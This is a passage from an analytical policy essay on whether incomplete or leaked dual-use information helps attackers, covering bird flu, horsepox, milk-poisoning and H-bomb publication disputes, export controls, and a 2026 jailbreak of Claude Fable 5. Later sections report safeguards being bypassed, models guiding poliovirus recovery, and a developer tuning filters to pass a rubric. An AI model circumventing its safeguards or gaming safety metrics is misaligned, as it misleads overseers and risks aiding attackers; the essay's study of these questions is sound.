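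NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the data were "not immediately enabling", meaning that they didn't appear to allow misuse in the near term. In the majority's reading of the papers, the mutations didn't produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic (likely to cause severe disease) and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The board added that Fouchier's paper should not include further information that would let someone make a virus with both properties. Unlike a rubric score, this judgement identified which missing information mattered.

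The six dissenters read the same manuscript and called it "immediately and directly enabling". They thought Fouchier's altered viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains. So the two sides disagreed about what the experiment had produced, even before considering who could repeat it. Eighteen advisers had the full text, the authors in the room and secret intelligence, and still could not agree whether the essential piece was missing. A few graders judging a leaked answer from an AI model have much less information.

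Several things had changed between the two meetings, so the reversal was not necessarily an admission that the first judgement was wrong. The board had new versions of the papers and new data. It also gave more weight to the benefits of publishing, because evidence had emerged that knowing the mutations might help officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. And it feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation on flu. The dissenters doubted these benefits, pointing out that wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones and that existing surveillance couldn't spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

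Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, criticised the process behind the reversal in a letter to the National Institutes of Health, as Richards reported in *Flu Review Criticized*. The US health secretary accepted the board's recommendations on 20 April. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, and both papers then appeared in full.

### Milk

The NSABB held its first meeting in June 2005, the same week that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper about poisoning milk. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modelled what would happen if a terrorist put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the US milk supply. The journal had planned to publish the paper on 25 May, but Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, asked it not to. In a letter quoted in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could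 Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, he called the paper "a road map for terrorists" and objected to its detail on doses and on weak points in the supply chain.

The journal delayed the paper for about a month and then published it without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, president of the academy that owns the journal, defended the decision in an editorial. According to the extracts in Reason's *Bioterrorism*, he argued that "a simple Google search" would turn up all the critical information in the paper that might help a terrorist. He also argued that other scientists could correct and improve an analysis only if they could read it, and that officials and the public needed to know about the danger.

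The Google argument doesn't fully answer Simonson's objection, which was that the paper was a map. A map can be useful even if every road on it is public knowledge. Wein and Liu had gathered scattered facts and worked out how they fitted together, as a model does when it assembles an answer from public sources. They believed that the people protecting the milk supply would learn something new from the result. Attackers might not gain much from it, since a defender has to compare many possible precautions, while an attacker needs only one method that works. But Alberts would have had to argue for that difference, because the public availability of the facts doesn't establish it.

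He had a better argument, which was that little was left to protect by June. Wein had already described the scenario in a *New York Times* article in May, and copies of the paper were circulating widely.

The delay did produce some evidence about how useful the paper was. According to CBS News, the academy learned in talks with officials that milk processing had improved since the 2001 attacks in ways the paper hadn't accounted for, so the country might be safer than Wein and Liu had estimated. They couldn't have judged this from public sources. Critics writing on the Federation of American Scientists website thought the scenario was unrealistic for a different reason. They objected to the suggestion in Wein's article that a lone terrorist could carry out the attack by following a manual from the internet, and thought he had misunderstood what terrorists are capable of.

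Nobody outside the academy had the power to settle the matter. Many journals had promised in 2003 to give such papers a special security review, and this paper had received one. In *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005), Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, said that the promise was "not sufficient" and that journals needed "real guidelines" for assessing a manuscript. Alberts himself suggested that the new advisory board use the paper as a case study.

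### Horsepox

In 2016, Canadian researchers told a WHO committee that they had made horsepox virus from scratch in six months for about $100,000, according to Berger (2024). Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to the smallpox virus, which survives only in two official stocks, in Russia and the United States. Critics wrote to journals urging them not to publish the work, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

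This time, the publisher defended the paper by saying that its benefits outweighed its risks, not that it left anything out. Two of the researchers, Noyce and Evans (2018), wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that the work showed "no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology". They had hoped the work would lead to new vaccines and cancer treatments.

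Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, rejected both points. In Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), he wrote that the techniques were "directly applicable" to recreating smallpox. He told CIDRAP that the promised benefits were "illusory" because nobody needed this work to make a smallpox vaccine. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* (2018), Inglesby agreed that publishing the process "lowers technical hurdles" to making smallpox.

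The argument that such viruses are already within reach is a weak defence of the paper that showed they were. Before the experiment, a capable team could not be sure that the method would work on a virus this large. Learning that it did could save them a lot of time and money, though a beginner would gain almost nothing from knowing it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on biosecurity, was also concerned about the press coverage that followed. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), he pointed out that publishing the methods led to coverage that spelled out their implications. People who would never have understood the paper could learn from that coverage why it mattered.

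### What written instructions leave out

All three disputes were about texts. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, thinks the texts were the wrong thing to judge. In the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014), she writes that the NSABB talked to Fouchier and Kawaoka but never visited their laboratories or interviewed the experimenters in depth. It therefore couldn't tell how much of the work depended on tacit knowledge. One of the two studies took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, and the resulting paper was eight pages long.

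Vogel's best example dates from 2002, when virologists at Stony Brook in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from scratch. Their paper raised the same fears as the later ones. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Vogel reports that the experiment worked only after the team had learned to recognise by eye and feel when one of its materials was ready. People without that skill failed to repeat the work, although they had the written protocols and free access to materials. Even among polio specialists, few found the skill easy to learn. These failures are better evidence for the claim than any of the publication disputes, because people had the text and tried to use it.

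Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University found the same problem on a much larger scale. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African weapons programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. In the Soviet programme, a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff succeeded only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the protocol to local equipment and conditions took three years of experiments.

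If trained staff with full instructions and a sample could get stuck, a novice with an incomplete answer should do far worse. The smaller programmes had further problems. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and employed doctors, engineers and microbiologists, but it lost some of its know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. It eventually sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), an article that preceded the book, argues that secrecy makes these problems worse because people who are hiding can't share what they learn.

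How reassuring this history is depends on what counts as failure. In a set of reviews of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), the political scientist Jacques Hymans complains that it never defines success. Hymans writes that the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the book says that the Soviets began large-scale tests of their anthrax weapon only in the late 1980s. A programme can be able to cause a massacre while falling well short of what an army needs, which is a weapon it can store, aim and use without killing its own troops. Hymans also points out that the book treats South Africa's programme as a failure, even though the programme achieved its leaders' main aim of making assassination weapons for death squads.

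Developers who cite these programmes to show that incomplete help is useless therefore need to say what it is useless for. The Soviet record is good evidence of how hard it is to build a reliable arsenal from documents, but weaker evidence about someone who would settle for one crude attack.

The same reviews describe how warnings can backfire. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group had considered biological weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. A critic who says that a paper or a chatbot lets anyone make such weapons may encourage people to try, even if the critic is wrong.

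### The RAND challenge

Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, think this tradition gives AI companies false comfort. They count knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily put it into words, so know-how stops being tacit once someone has described it. They break technical work into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model can describe these elements.

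Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned largely from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Breivik's notes show that besides following instructions, he had to choose between methods, work around shortages and deal with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey say that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory techniques people use to work with animal viruses.

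Brent and McKelvey also tested Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, and report that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Vogel used a similar experiment to show that written protocols are not enough. The two findings are compatible, because Brent and McKelvey judged the accuracy of what the models wrote, and the people in Vogel's account failed in the lab despite having accurate instructions.

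Breivik acquired his practical skill by trial and error, which is strong evidence against the view that such skill can come only from a teacher. But Brent and McKelvey picked him because he succeeded, and his case doesn't show how many others tried and gave up. Complicated chemistry is also a poor guide to work with living things. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that microorganisms evolve and react to small differences in handling, so the same steps can give different results.

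Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has also answered the argument about words, without naming the RAND paper, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She objects to analysts who treat tacit knowledge as a collection of laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet. She accepts that some of it is like that, but says people also do important things without realising it, so they couldn't describe them, and some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. She adds that a novice can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, that even correct advice has to be adapted to local water, equipment and supplies, and that making an agent is only the first stage of making a weapon.

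Other specialists disagree about how large the barrier is. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, accepts that AI could contribute to biological weapons but says that the possibility "remains distant". A recent Belfer Center report is closer to Brent and McKelvey's view and says that language models can already help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". Olvera takes a middle position in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that the barrier is real today but won't last, because automated laboratories will do more and more of the work that now requires hands-on skill. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that she had exaggerated even the present difficulty, and that most of the techniques she described need only basic training. The reader blamed Aum Shinrikyo's failure on "freakish incompetence" and pointed to a cult in Oregon that carried out a more successful attack in 1984.

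Brent and McKelvey seem right that much of what people call tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, and a model can supply that part. But that help was not enough for most of the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

The older history is mostly about documents, which can't answer questions, and neither side makes much of this limitation. The workers at Stepnogorsk had the documents but were stuck until they were visited by people who could look at the problem and explain what was wrong. A model can't show anyone how to hold a pipette, but it can suggest why an experiment failed. Evidence that people fail with written protocols is therefore less reassuring about a jailbreak that allows a long conversation than about one that yields a single page of text.

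### Has the claim held?

No known attack has followed from any of the three papers. Those who defended publication at the time can fairly say that events have not proved them wrong, but the absence of a known attack does not show that the texts were too incomplete to use.

If nobody has tried to carry out an attack using a text, the lack of an attack is not evidence of whether the text would help. Perhaps nobody has ever tried to misuse the bird flu papers, in which case the lack of attacks since 2012 reflects a lack of intent and doesn't show what the papers would have made possible. Even if five groups had tried to follow one of the papers and all had failed, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a success rate as high as 45 per cent.

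An attack wouldn't settle the question either. If someone released an altered flu virus, investigators would have to work out whether the attacker had needed Fouchier's paper or could have managed with other sources. Defenders of publication would say, perhaps correctly, that the information was available anyway.

Attempts to repeat an experiment, as in the poliovirus case, are more informative because failures are common enough to count and people can find out what caused them. Researchers could do the same with harmless organisms, giving a new team only the published text. The interviews Vogel wanted the NSABB to conduct would cost even less. The people who did the work could at least have told the board how many of their problems the manuscript left out.

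The board's majority also judged only that the bird flu papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term. It may well have been right, but the papers are still available and the tools for using them have improved. A reader who is missing a step can now ask a model, whereas in 2012 they had to find an expert willing to explain it.

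## How has the claim fared in export control and state secrecy?

Governments were deciding which documents are too harmless to restrict long before AI companies did, and long before the US directive of June 2026 to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. Export officials decide whether a manual can go abroad without a licence, and courts decide whether a magazine can print information its writer has worked out. Some of their thresholds for usefulness are old enough to have a track record.

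### What the rules count as useful

The US Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They define "technology" as information, such as drawings and manuals. The rules list controlled capabilities and restrict the information "required" for each one, meaning only the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the listed level of capability.

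Suppose the rules covered bread ovens that hold their temperature to within one degree. A drawing of the thermostat that achieves this would need a licence, but a drawing of the door would not, because ordinary ovens have doors too.

An exporter who wants to send a document abroad without a licence has two main arguments. One is that the rules don't apply because the information is already published or comes from research the exporter means to publish. The other is that the document contains only what an ordinary, unlisted product would also need. This second argument requires the exporter to identify which details matter, so a single page can need a licence even when a fifty-page manual doesn't.

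The "required" test measures what information contributes to the product, not what the reader lacks, so a foreign engineer who can already make the thermostat but is stuck on the door can legally get the missing piece. Officials can partly make up for this by looking at the buyer. In European export law, an item's destination and intended use can also decide whether it needs a licence, as Charatsis explains in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*.

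The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts such information from export controls if the researcher intends to publish it. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this holds even if no journal accepts the paper. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns staff that a project loses the exemption if they accept limits on publication or on foreign participants.

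The baseline is therefore whatever anyone has published, much as in California's AI law. But this means the controls apply to a finding only while its author holds it back, even though publication makes it easier for an attacker to get. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an analysis of the horsepox experiment, points out that even discussing unpublished research with someone outside the United States would need a licence. If journals had cut the methods from the bird flu papers, US controls would have kept those methods from health officials abroad.

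The exemption covers only the export rules. In a worked example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a researcher's Department of Energy grant requires clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not bring the paper under the export rules, but it could lead to penalties under other laws. A separate law covers nuclear weapons, and the government used it against a magazine in 1979.

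### The H-bomb article

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article about how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. The writer, a freelancer named Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act.

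The government had to argue that the information was useful, while the publisher argued that it was commonplace. Officials accepted that some of it was public. They applied the mosaic theory to a private writer, claiming the power to restrict even public facts if those facts threatened immediate and irreparable harm once "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge found that Morland's article contained vital concepts that he could not find in public sources. He added that even the public parts had taken skill to assemble, because Morland had to recognise which facts were relevant and ask the right questions. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country "move faster" by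 avoiding blind alleys. Only five countries had the weapon, 26 years after the first successful test. On 26 March he issued an injunction against publishing the disputed parts, the first of its kind that he knew of.

Warren had in mind a reader who has nearly everything they need except an idea, like the well-resourced team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. He also measured usefulness by the time saved, and a study that counts only how many people succeed would miss that.

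The missing idea, the basic "secret", took up eleven lines of the manuscript, according to a statement reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Removing those lines would hardly have changed the manuscript's score on a rubric.

Experts disagreed about what people outside the government's weapons programmes already knew or could work out. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the design concepts were not in the public literature and that he didn't believe scientists outside the programmes knew them. Scientists on the other side thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the concepts from public documents and ordinary reasoning. Both could be right, because a good physicist may be able to work out a fact that nobody has printed. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but decided that it would only add opinions.

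The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction in June, after it emerged that the government had declassified two secret reports by mistake. They had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the essential secret. In his second ruling, he held that a mistaken release did not legally put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them.

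Newspapers and magazines had also begun to print guesses about the secret. Warren thought an accurate account differed markedly from a list of ideas that might or might not matter. He had a point, because someone with twenty candidate ideas, of which three are right, has 1,140 possible sets of three to choose from, and an authoritative source removes that work. However, the lawsuit was a hint that the design was right, since the government had little reason to go to court over a wrong one.

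The injunction lasted less than six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then set out the key principles in another letter. A Madison newspaper published it in September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

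Some officials suspected that Hansen had help. Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* that the Energy Department had found similarities between his letter and the government's secret court filings. Government lawyers described some of that secret material as more sensitive than Morland's article. The magazine's lawyers denied breaking the court's secrecy order. If the suspicions were right, the government's effort to show that Morland's article was dangerous helped to produce Hansen's letter.

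Warren rejected the magazine's claim because he found that no public source matched the article, and because he thought separate public facts became more useful when combined. But his finding about public sources no longer held by the end of the year.

The government already had evidence that outsiders could make substantial progress without secrets. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public information. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. They did not have to build it, so the result is evidence only about design, not about how far a country could get without the materials.

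### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium, which can then fuel a reactor or a bomb. The United States blocked a Brazilian attempt to buy West German centrifuges in 1954, and in 1960 it agreed with its allies to keep the technology secret, as Burr recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. That policy assumed that the information still public would be too incomplete for anyone to build a centrifuge from it.

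The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study in which Union Carbide, the government's own contractor, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for a weapons programme. To do it quickly, such a country would need help from more experienced countries, the kind of help Pakistan later had.

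In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) compared the policy with the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly every state can now make the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. According to Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help.

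Kemp also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that technology had once been a real barrier but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. The work had needed the best engineering tools of the 1950s, and ordinary industry later had better ones.

The public information had been too incomplete to be useful. That changed even where nobody leaked the rest, because countries could fill the gaps themselves as their tools improved.

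Kemp's history is weaker evidence about whether secrecy delayed anyone. A count of the countries that succeeded doesn't show how long each would have taken with a full set of plans. If secrecy had delayed every programme by ten years, the same countries could still have succeeded. The history also leaves out governments that never started because the work looked too hard.

There are signs that withholding knowledge slowed the less experienced programmes. Union Carbide expected it to, and Jenkins notes that Kemp does not dismiss controls altogether. Kemp told MIT News that their own institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology barriers can make such problems worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found something similar in biological weapons programmes, where poor management wasted good information.

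The assumption behind the secrecy policy was probably true for a decade or two and then stopped being true. In Kemp's view, "half-century-old technology controls cannot possibly hold up forever". An AI developer doesn't need its claim to last that long, but it can't count on two decades either, because the next generation of models could help fill the gaps in a leaked answer.

### A licence to publish

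On 19 April 2012, three weeks after the US biosecurity board voted for publishing the bird flu papers, Dutch ministers told parliament that Ron Fouchier needed an export licence before he could submit his paper to *Science*. Their letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Dutch government, 2012), explains that European rules require a licence to export detailed information about developing or producing listed pathogens. The ministers considered the manuscript detailed enough to need one.

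*Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) reports that no European government had made such a demand before. Exporting without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper outright, but that export control was the only legal tool they had for assessing its risks.

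Thirty experts met at the foreign ministry on 23 April, though the Dutch government later said the meeting was not meant to reach conclusions. Fouchier applied for his licence under protest the next day and received it three days later. In granting it, the Dutch government cited the US board's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow that advice. Enemark found it unclear how the Dutch had weighed the risks and benefits for themselves.

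Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. The European rules exempt information already "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Fouchier argued that both exemptions applied, because others had published his methods years earlier and he only wanted to understand how flu viruses spread.

In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the study went beyond known methods, because the team had selected and described the changes that worked. It also took *Science*'s interest as a sign that the findings were new. On the second exemption, the court held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", as CIDRAP reported in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). The judges added that scientists can't decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

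The Haarlem court had reached much the same view as Warren. The defence in both cases argued that every part was public, and the judges treated the selection of the right parts as new information.

But the Haarlem court was judging whether the paper was new, not whether it was useful, and a new result can still be no help to an attacker.

The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds on 18 June 2015 (the date Kanetake gives in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*). Fouchier had received his licence without conditions and had suffered no damage, so the court held that the lower court should never have heard the case. It did not decide whether his research was basic, or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed the requirement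 still applied. Anyone who objected would have to go to court before applying for a licence.

The baseline for Fouchier's paper is therefore still unsettled in law. The rules also had gaps unrelated to usefulness. Fouchier told CIDRAP that the 2013 ruling would not affect his planned work on H7N9, another dangerous bird flu virus, because H7N9 wasn't on the European list. Van der Bruggen thought publishing in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, although the paper could spread worldwide within minutes. And Fouchier had already announced his first results at a conference in Malta.

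Under US rules, the same paper would probably have been exempt. The American definition of fundamental research for arms exports, which Berkeley Lab quotes, covers "basic and applied research" if researchers ordinarily publish the results, so a practical goal would not have disqualified the paper. According to Charatsis, the US government relied on its advisory board instead of export controls. Still, Orr, a biologist at the US Commerce Department, took the bird flu affair as a warning. *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations* adv
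ised researchers to check before starting a project whether it could later fall outside the exemption.

Enemark thinks European governments should have an option between banning a paper and letting everyone read it. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", which would let a scientist send the full findings to a list of approved recipients. Officials would then have to vet the readers, as Anthropic does for users of its strongest biological capabilities, instead of deciding whether a shortened paper was too incomplete to misuse. The plan's weakness is that it would also send the findings to diplomats from every state in the Biological Weapons Convention, which would make them hard to keep secret.

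### Limits on computers and chips

Export officials also set numerical limits on computers and chips. A government can count these goods and license each sale, whereas a leaked answer is easy to copy. But the limits resemble a rubric cut-off, because officials use a single figure to decide which items to control.

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed to countries it distrusted. One worry was that computers can simulate nuclear reactions without a test explosion, which Kanetake gives as an example of civilian equipment with a military use. In December 2000, Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), reported that the system was ineffective. Buyers could link machines below the limit into a cluster that performed well above it.

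Suppose only machines rated above 100 units of speed need an export licence, and a buyer imports ten rated at 90 without one. If linking them wastes 30 per cent of their combined power, the cluster still runs at 630 units.

This was a failure to account for what several machines could do together, even though officials could easily estimate it, since ten identical machines can do up to ten times the work of one. The combined usefulness of leaked answers can't be calculated this way.

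Limits on AI chips failed differently. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The main limit covered only chips that reached both a set processing speed and a set rate of data exchange with other chips. The second threshold mattered because AI developers link thousands of chips together. Nvidia, the leading maker, then offered Chinese customers the A800. It had the same processing speed as the restricted A100 but exchanged data a third more slowly, which put it just outside the rule.

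Nvidia had broken no law. The rule was flawed because a chip could fall below one of its two thresholds and still be very useful for AI. The thresholds were also public, so a company with a strong reason to stay below them could redesign its product within months. In October 2023, the department dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on processing power relative to a chip's size, partly to stop buyers from using many smaller chips instead.

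An AI developer that adjusts its filters until leaked answers score below half on a rubric is in a position similar to Nvidia's. It can meet the target by removing whatever the rubric counts, and what remains may still be useful.

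## What happened when the claim was put to the US government in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of a leak, and Anthropic replied that the leak was no use to attackers. Part of the dispute was easier to check because it was about software rather than biology. Anyone can give two models the same program and compare what they find.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to trusted partners for defensive work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials two days later to share a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so officials may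 have taken its warning more seriously than a rival's.

Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that President Trump approved the decision to cut off access.

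The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the order the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

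### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argued in its statement on the day of the order that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find those flaws without a jailbreak. It added that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would essentially stop.

Anthropic then reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and tested weaker models on the same flaws. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find everything Fable had found. Anthropic also acknowledged that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

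This is much more direct evidence than a rubric score, because it compares the leaked answers with what people could get elsewhere. But Anthropic tested what the researchers had obtained, which may be less than the jailbreak could have given them. A researcher who wants to warn a developer can stop as soon as the safeguards fail, without trying the most dangerous request. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test in which someone used the technique to look for flaws that only Mythos can find.

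Anthropic also doesn't report how often each model succeeded. Suppose Fable finds a certain kind of flaw every time and a weaker model finds it once in fifty attempts. Both can find it, but if 1,000 programs each contain one such flaw, scanning each program once would find all 1,000 flaws with Fable and about 20 with the weaker model.

Anthropic's classification of the leak is also open to dispute. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the jailbreak only let through requests within that margin. But Anthropic's published list of what the classifiers should block puts developing exploits in a higher-risk category. Demonstrating a minor flaw is much less serious than attacking a power grid, so Anthropic may well be right, but it is hard to judge without seeing the Amazon report.

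Anthropic shared it with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. In her view, the model had done what defenders need every AI model to do.

### What officials said

The administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Most of the other explanations came from people Axios did not name. One of them, who was familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

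An administration official also told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This official was comparing the models themselves, while Anthropic was comparing the leaked answers with other models' answers. Even a harmless leak can be a sign that the safeguards are weak, which matters more when the model behind them is unusually dangerous, and showing that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws doesn't address that concern.

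Evidence about how much further an attacker could get would be a better answer. Anthropic could point to thousands of hours of testing that found no universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing Fable's model card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The best testers may therefore get past safeguards in less than a week, even if those safeguards stop most people for much longer.

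The government never publicly explained what it thought an attacker could do with the leak. Anthropic says the order contained no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence by then. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported on 17 June that the letter had still not been made public. When the controls ended, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had never explained them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials rejected the comparison with weaker models or thought it irrelevant. Officials also didn't say how much help from a leak they would tolerate, or why they restricted foreigners when an American could misuse the same answers.

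*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI models but decided not to publish it. Developers still have no public government threshold to cite when arguing that a leak falls below it.

Independent experts criticised both sides' procedures. CNAS thought the severity of the leak was unresolved and wanted the government to set up a standing process for such cases. It proposed that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before officials choose a response. Under this process, the two agencies would have made the comparison with other models instead of Anthropic.

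In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and colleagues make a complaint closer to the officials' own. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. The article says that developers listen to people who report jailbreaks, but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to fix them and don't guarantee that they will act. This criticism applies to the whole industry and doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about the Amazon report, but it suggests why officials might not want to rely on a developer's own assessment.

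### What Anthropic gave to end the order

Anthropic maintained that the leak was harmless, but it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that "isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker". Anthropic offers no separate evidence for this repeated claim.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Even before the change, the filters were almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

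When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, an attacker could still get nearly everything the Amazon researchers obtained, even with the fix. The fix could still be worthwhile if someone might have developed the technique into something worse, but that possibility is also a reason to doubt that the tests settled the matter.

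Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". FAR.AI later tested four leading models under identical conditions, trying to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attempts, but getting past those on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI published this in July, so it is not evidence about the filters that Amazon's researchers faced in June. Both findings are about how hard it is to get an answer, so they don't show whether the answers in the Amazon report were useful.

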